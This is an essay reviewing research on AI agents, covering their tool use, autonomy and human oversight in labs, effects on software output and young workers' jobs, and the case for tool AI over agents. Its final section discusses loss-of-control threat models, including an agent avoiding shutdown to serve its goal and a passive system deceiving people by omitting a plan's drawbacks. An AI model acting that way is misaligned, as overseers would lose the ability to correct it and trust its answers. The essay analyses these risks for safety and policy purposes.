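### Tools that read and tools that act

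Anthropic's logs show what people ask one company's models to do. To see what agents more generally can do, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools (functions an agent can call) that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All follow the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for connecting agents to other software.

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, for instance by searching for concert tickets, and reasoning tools analyze it. Action tools change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. If an insurer's agent can only read policies, its mistakes affect the customer only after a person acts on them, whereas an agent with a payment tool can send the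 money itself.

The share of action tools in total use rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months, driven by general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. This is the clearest sign in any of these records that agents are moving from advice to action, and the evidence doesn't come from a company that sells agents. But Stein measured use by downloads, which cover about a quarter of the tools. Developers download tools in packages of 11 on average, so a download doesn't show which tools an agent calls, or whether it calls any.

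Most action tools support tasks that Stein rates as medium-stakes, such as editing files. A minority support high-stakes tasks, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The ratings come from a US database that scores occupations from 0 to 100 by how much their decisions matter, and a tool counts as high-stakes if the occupation it supports scores above 75. This is only a rough guide to the damage a tool can do, because an edit that would be harmless in a draft could be serious in the only copy of a customer database.

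Software development accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads, so the rise of action tools mostly reflects how programmers work. Developers also increasingly use AI to build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new packages in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

### How long agents run and when people step in

An agent with powerful tools may still stop every minute to ask permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code's turns, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

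Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly concedes, because an agent may finish such a task in minutes. Data from Anthropic's own staff is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by a Claude model, doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

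Claude Code requires a person to approve every action by default, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions gave this blanket approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring. The higher interruption rate suggests that some experienced users are watching, although they may also be attempting harder tasks that need more correction. In the 91 percent of turns without an interruption, the log looks the same whether the user watched and was satisfied or wasn't watching. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 percent, followed by impatience with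 an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17 percent. The logs don't record the errors users missed, so experiments are needed to test whether users catch the errors that matter.

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11 percent were to ask for approval or confirmation.

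Human involvement in actions taken through the programming interface was lowest on the most complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The figure for all tasks was 73 percent, which is an upper limit because the labeling model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

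Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if regulators agreed, and its data measure users' preferences rather than safety. It acknowledges that the findings come mostly from programming, where people can test the output, and may not carry over to law, medicine or finance.

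Experience seems to have the opposite effect in chat. In the March edition of the Index, people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more with Claude and delegated less than newer users. When Anthropic compared users on the same narrowly defined task, the experienced users' conversations were also about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed, again as judged by Claude. Anthropic had previously guessed that sophisticated users would automate more. Perhaps experienced users delegate work to agents and keep chat for what they want to think through. But early adopters differ from later ones, and those who found Claude useless have left, so the comparison isn't enough to establish that experience changes users' habits.

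### AI companies' records of their own research

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and they have begun to publish figures on their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that these companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and what they use computing power for. The first measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction under a person's supervision.

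Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so collaboration was still by far the most common arrangement. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

These are Anthropic's own figures, compiled from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic admits the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. A lot of work could also move from AL3 to AL4 if the raters drew the line between "large parts" and "most" of a task slightly differently.

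METR has had unusual access to check such claims, but outsiders can't fully follow its reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

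Supervision at this scale is mostly automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at around 50 of the most serious cases. Employees also supervise the agents they start, but they can't read everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents employees worked with interactively logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical staff half the working week.

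Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of the total in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The models of checking predict this bottleneck in human input, though here the input includes instructions and decisions as well as checks.

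OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, but they use a stricter test, counting only tasks that agents completed without needing help. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents still failed or needed a person to step in on most research tasks of four to eight hours. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which count work that a person supervises.

Both companies' accounts nevertheless describe a similar division of labor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. In a study of customers' sessions, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Licklider proposed a similar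 arrangement in 1960, except that his computers did only the routine part.

### What users want from AI

Usage logs show what people do with existing AI products, which may not be what they want. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Over half hoped that in ten years an economy shaped by AI would offer some form of meaningful work in collaboration with AI, careers that still mattered, or new industries and jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their work. Many people evidently want to collaborate with AI on some tasks and hand others over to it.

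Current products offer only a crude choice between delegating work to AI and collaborating with it. A writer who wants to delegate her invoices and collaborate on her essays can use an agent for the invoices and chat for the essays, but the agent will also write an essay from a single prompt. Steering it along the way takes more effort than letting it finish, which is the design problem Unger and Narayanan describe. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents mostly named work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation. The most experienced also named building trust and managing people, and a single prompt tends to leave out all of these parts of a job.

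The survey respondents who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. They may be optimistic because delegation has served them well, or they may delegate because they are enthusiastic about AI. The survey is weak evidence about workers in general, because it sampled regular Claude users. Thirty percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent of respondents were women. Warehouse and call-center workers whose employers have installed an agent don't choose how much to delegate, and they probably aren't in the sample.

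### Why use is not value

The records suggest that people and firms are delegating more work to AI, mainly in software and through agents. Collaboration has not declined in chat. Neither finding shows which kind of use creates more value, because the Index counts conversations without measuring their value.

Suppose an insurer's software has Claude sort 10,000 emails a month and saves 20 seconds on each. In the same month, one of its lawyers spends an afternoon revising a contract clause with Claude, and the revision prevents a $100,000 dispute. The sorting saves about 56 hours, worth some $3,300 at $60 an hour. More than 99.9 percent of the insurer's records would count as automation, but almost all of the value would come from the lawyer's conversation. If the dispute were small enough and there were enough emails, most of the value would come from the sorting.

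Anthropic has tried to measure value more directly by looking at wages and computing costs. In the June edition, work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as those from the lowest-paid third. Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Because people stayed more involved in the better-paid work, Anthropic sees this as closer to augmenting labor than to displacing it. But an occupation's usual wage doesn't measure what the result was worth to anyone, and a conversation can also be long because Claude kept making mistakes.

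Users' own estimates don't settle the question either. In the survey, 86 percent said AI made them faster, but the programmers in METR's first trial said the same when AI had slowed them down.

A firm's gains may also depend on changes that transcripts don't show. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. If an insurer lets an AI agent settle simple claims and moves its handlers to disputed ones, the logs record the claims the agent settled but not the handlers' better decisions, which would appear in the company's accounts, if anywhere.

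## Firm output and employment after adoption

A company's accounts mix the effects of AI with everything else that affects the business, so researchers usually measure something between a finished task and a sale. In software, they often use the pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before it is added to the shared version.

### A company that set out to double its output

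*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer called for using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't cap their use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

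AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In their preferred estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The gain was about 12 percent when someone started using AI, and it grew with use. But people who write more code also accumulate more AI use, so higher output may partly explain the higher use. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds over time.

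The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large, long-established projects.

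### What happened to review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table applies the human review shares to the growth in pull requests.

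| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| With human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that went through without human review rose to about nine times its earlier level. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. In the models of checking, full human review caps the gain from AI, and this company avoided that cap by giving up full review.

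When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than a developer's other code of similar size. So far, He and colleagues find no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss defects that take months to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up at first but accumulated technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later work harder.

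He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case because it had a generous budget, many new projects and a management that wanted AI to succeed. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 developers beyond merged pull requests to release, using public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compares each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

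They also distinguished three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
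|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Developers who adopt newer tools usually keep the older ones, so Demirer and colleagues add the tools' estimated effects together. MIT Sloan and others have publicized the resulting comparison, in which coding activity rises by up to 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Only the first figure includes autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves and Demirer and colleagues couldn't separate the agents' contribution to releases from the developers' own. For autocomplete and interactive agents alone, commits rise by about 140 percent, still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases. These data don't show whether handing over whole tasks produces more finished software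 than working alongside an agent.

Interactive agents raised releases about twice as much as autocomplete did, but a smaller share of the extra coding reached users. Releases grew 28 percent as much as commits did among autocomplete users and 19 percent as much among users of interactive agents. The table's comparison is imperfect because the autocomplete users adopted in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

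Some of the increase in coding may not be due to AI, because people often adopt a tool when they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found 23 percent more commits among its adopters. Even if that entire effect came from busy projects, most of the gain from interactive agents would remain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop between coding and releases with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for human effort. If code output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

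(θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when code output rises by 1 percent. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 percent, so most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. Faster reviewing, or an AI tool that took over part of the later stages, would help far more than faster writing.

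The extra releases haven't yet attracted many users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The added apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. These data leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where an insurer would see most of its gains.

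### Agents in firms that already used AI

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analyzed tens of thousands of Cursor users in the study that comes closest to comparing agents with assistants inside the same companies. Schulz, writing for the company that makes Cursor, reports that businesses merged 39 percent more pull requests after its agent became the default. Many of these businesses presumably already used Cursor's simpler features, so the figure may be closer to the added value of an agent than a comparison with no AI would be. But the figure comes from the vendor's summary, and it again measures pull requests, not releases or revenue.

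Sarkar also found that nearly two-thirds of opening messages to the agent asked it to write code, while others asked it to explain an error or draw up a plan, according to the trade publication LeadDev. Experienced programmers were more likely to ask for explanations and plans, so even with an agent available, they often used it as an assistant.

He and colleagues report that Heilman and colleagues found a similar gain at Microsoft, where 16,223 engineers produced about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Some of that AI use could be a result of engineers having more work to finish, rather than a cause of the higher output.

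Researchers disagree about why the gains grow. He et al. link the growth to each developer's accumulated use of AI, though they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer et al. think better models are the more likely cause. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits leveled off and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Late adopters will catch up quickly if better models are the main cause, but companies that started early will keep an advantage for a while if practice matters more.

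### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study many occupations besides software, using ADP payroll records from firms with a total of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and compare employment by age since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

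By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

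The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs. For example, an insurer that uses AI to handle simple claims may keep all 20 of its handlers but stop hiring trainees, so the people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired.

In the first version of the study, published in August 2025, the authors also used Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude to examine whether the kind of AI use mattered. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly automated tasks, but did not follow that pattern where users mostly augmented their own work.

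The 2026 version tests automation, augmentation and the overall amount of AI use together. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from zero for those over 40. A higher augmentation score was not significantly associated with employment growth for the young, but it was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers in their forties. For beginners, then, AI that complements people has coincided with fewer job losses but no visible job creation.

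### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and several of their own checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The most serious check involves education, because the occupations most exposed to AI also employ more graduates. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9 points and leaves it only weakly significant. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

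The national picture is also milder. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could be zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects revised population weights. The ADP sample also contains unusually many large firms. The survey deserves considerable weight as evidence of how young Americans in general have fared, though it doesn't yet cover the period when agents spread.

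The timing is ambiguous too. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their relative decline began before ChatGPT. They have fallen behind by roughly 30 points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only reversed the earlier boom. The other 17 came after late 2022 and took young workers' relative position below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

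Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as a rival cause. Juniors are harder to train remotely, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. They find that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll data, the 18-point difference shrank only to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings rather than payroll data. Accounting for higher interest rates hardly changed the estimate.

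In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on either. Graduates could still be facing fewer openings, since that needn't change the pay or hours of people who already have jobs. The Danish results also predate most AI agents. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

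AI plausibly caused part of the gap among young workers, but nobody has shown how much. The best evidence is the link with automation, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt beginners most in the occupations where people use Claude to automate.

### Patents and new job titles

The usage labels date from March 2025 or later, more than two years after the comparison starts, so they can't show whether anyone could have distinguished automating from augmenting technology beforehand. Patents go back further, and inventors write them before most firms have adopted the invention.

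Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared the wording of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled a description of what an occupation produces, and as automating if it resembled a description of the tasks that workers perform. A patent for a new fiber-optic connector would tend to count as augmenting for cable installers, and one for a robot that pulls cable through walls as automating. The economists also tracked the job titles that the Census Bureau added to its index over the decades, as a sign that new kinds of work had appeared.

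New job titles appeared more often in occupations with many augmenting patents, and demand for labor grew there. Automating patents reduced demand for labor. This is the best historical evidence that the distinction between augmentation and automation matters for workers, and it supports Acemoglu and colleagues' emphasis on new tasks.

These findings don't show that a government could use patents to certify a tool as pro-worker. The economists found an average relationship in hindsight, across many inventions and several decades. An occupation can also score high on both measures at once. Patents can't show how employers will use an invention, which is especially uncertain for a general-purpose language model. A funding agency could reasonably use such scores to choose between broad areas of research, but they would be little better than a guess for judging a single product.

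### Who captures the gains

Workers' base pay has so far reflected little of the gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs, so some experienced workers may have received gains that these data omit.

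AI vendors do gain financially. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so each one cost much more in AI fees.

Whether the company profited depends on what the extra pull requests were worth. Suppose a developer costs $10,000 a month and AI raises output by 46 percent, as in He and colleagues' preferred estimate. If the extra pull requests were as valuable as the earlier ones, the gain would be $4,600, and the vendor would collect about 19 percent of it. But in Demirer and colleagues' data on interactive agents, releases grew only 31 percent as much as pull requests. If value grew as much as releases did, the gain would be about $1,430, and the vendor would collect 60 percent. The company could raise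 its share by merging even more code that no one has read, but it would also have to pay for any defects its reviewers would have caught.

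## The argument that assistive AI would lower catastrophic risk

A software company that merges code nobody has read can usually repair the defects later. Advocates of tool AI worry about failures that nobody could repair, and they think society can avoid them without giving up most of what AI offers. Their argument has three premises:

1. Loss of control requires AI systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals.
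2. Most of AI's benefits don't require such systems.
3. Society can build AI that delivers those benefits without also building such systems.

If all three hold, society can have most of the benefits without the risk of losing control, although people could still misuse the tools.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sees the greatest danger in AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of tasks, and intelligence as competence at them. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is extremely capable but does only one thing. A question-answering "oracle" could be general and capable without acting.

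Aguirre argues that only people now combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at a high level, and that an AI system that did so could replace them outright. It would also be very hard to control, because it could plan in any field, carry out its plans without permission and outthink anyone who tried to stop it. People keep some control if any of the three properties is missing. A narrow system can't plan outside its field, a weak one is easy to outwit, and a passive one has to wait for someone to act on its answers.

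*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Almost any goal would give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. For example, if an insurer gave an agent the goal of settling as many claims as possible, the agent couldn't settle any after being switched off, so avoiding shutdown would serve its goal even though nobody asked for that. The argument is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood of a catastrophe is unknown. They recommend caution because the harm could extend to human extinction.

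Taking away a system's ability to act wouldn't be enough, because its answers influence the people who read them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out the plan's worst drawback. A passive system with hidden goals could pursue them by choosing what to tell people. The first premise is therefore strongest as a claim about goals, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive or resist people.

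### The benefits Aguirre expects from tools

Aguirre expects AI tools to speed up medicine and science, improve education and strengthen democratic debate. He thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without other kinds of AI. One of his examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which used about 1/100,000 of the computation that GPT-4 did. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of growth, though this is an opinion rather than an estimate.

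Aguirre admits that cures would take longer to find without more advanced AI, and he considers this a real drawback. He still favors waiting, because humanity could build advanced agents later, once it knew how to do so safely, but might never recover from a catastrophe. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but people who would die before the delayed cures arrived would gain nothing from waiting.

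How much growth a society would give up by forgoing agents depends on what counts as a tool. In Sytsma's model, forgoing them typically lowers annual growth by 2.6 percentage points, but his tools only help researchers. Aguirre's definition of tool AI includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents", which developers could combine into larger systems that people can follow and stop. An insurer could still let an agent settle claims, provided the agent could do nothing else. Aguirre wants developers to state the probability that a system's autonomous parts will fail and to justify that estimate, ideally with a mathematical proof. So far, programmers can prove such properties only for fairly short programs.

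With tools defined this broadly, the second premise is plausible for the next decade or two, because society would keep much of the gain from supervised delegation. Society would also have an option that Jones's model leaves out because it treats growth and risk as coming from one technology. The premise is weaker over longer periods, when requiring human approval would slow growth.

### Scientist AI

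Bengio and colleagues want to build AI that is highly intelligent but has no goals. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each is. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose an insurer asks whether a warehouse fire started in the office. The world model assigns a 70 percent probability to faulty wiring and 30 percent to arson. The probability that the fire started in the office is 90 percent under the wiring theory and 20 percent under the arson theory, so the inference machine returns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. Weighing both theories, instead of relying only on the likelier one, protects against overconfidence.

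Today's language models learn to imitate people and then to produce answers that people approve of, and Bengio and colleagues think either kind of training can instill unwanted goals. Scientist AI would treat a text as evidence that someone made a claim. If a warehouse owner writes that the fire started in the kitchen, the system has to explain why he wrote that, and one possible explanation is that he is lying. Each question also has a single correct probability, given the data and the system's initial assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. Real systems only approximate that probability, though more computing power should bring them closer to it.

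Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. In July 2026 it published a formal safety case for the part of the system that makes predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to understate dangers in a coordinated way across many answers, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers.

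The safety case depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training pushes the predictor's errors in the same direction. As a simplified example, suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor understates the danger in 20 separate answers, and each error has a one-in-ten chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10^20. If a single flaw in training distorted all 20 answers, the harm would be far more likely.

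The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the predictor. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the experiments that would test the assumptions are proposals, and the organization is now working on agentic extensions. LawZero has found that existing language models could often tell when researchers had disturbed their internal computations, but those experiments don't test Scientist AI itself.

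Critics doubt that developers can keep goals out of an AI system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective, even if they don't want it to. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI will fail in the same ways as agents. The first objection concerns current training methods, which Scientist AI is meant to replace. But the safety proof doesn't show that a system trained in the new way would be as capable as its competitors. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a separate question with its own assumptions.

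### Why competition favors agents

Gwern argues that people will choose agents even if good tools exist, because agents act faster and also learn better.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, which is also the principle behind the sixfold limit on fully reviewed work. However fast the other steps become, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole process. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program, so speeding up the rest can never make the program more than twice as fast. As the machine's part gets faster, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the firm has more to gain by removing her.

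The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the software's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern sees a similar decline in the US drone program, which struggled to hire enough pilots and showed signs that operational pressure was reducing human control to a formality.

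Gwern also argues that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to compute, which examples to study and what to try. Suppose it has to find a cutoff on a scale of 1,000 steps, such as the repair bill above which an insurer should send an inspector. With random examples, it would need on the order of 1,000 to find the exact step. If it can pick each example from the middle of the remaining range, it needs about 10, because each answer halves the range. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that no human game contained.

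Finally, Gwern points out that an agent can limit itself to answering questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps, provided it has learned when to act. But Gwern leaves out the value of knowing that a system won't act. An agent that only answers questions now may later do something else, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control.

The argument about learning supports a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws, because much of what Gwern counts as agency happens inside the computation. Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model focus on the relevant parts of a text, is one example. A chatbot that only drafts letters uses attention, and this doesn't make it harder to switch off. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside a simulated board. Bengio and colleagues add that a system without goals could use its probability estimates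 to design good experiments. Someone would still have to run those experiments, so agents keep their advantage where a system has to act in the real world to learn, as a robot does when it practices gripping objects.

The argument about speed is harder to answer. Stein found a growing share of action tools in agents' software, which fits Gwern's prediction. But assistance still saves more time than agents do on work that is hard to check. Gwern's reading list includes a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents.

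### Liability, licenses and treaties

Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Aguirre wants governments to use the law to change what is profitable. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were negligent. In some cases executives would be criminally liable. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only the ordinary rules.

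Liability works only if companies can pay for the damage they cause. Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. If the company has only $20 billion, its expected payment is $20 million a year, so it would choose the agent. Mandatory insurance would narrow the gap between expected damage and expected payment, but no insurer could cover the largest disasters, and no one could be compensated after human extinction. Aguirre considers liability the wrong long-term mechanism for preventing harm on that scale, but proposes it because courts could apply it while governments set up a licensing system that would require safety guarantees before anyone builds the most capable models.

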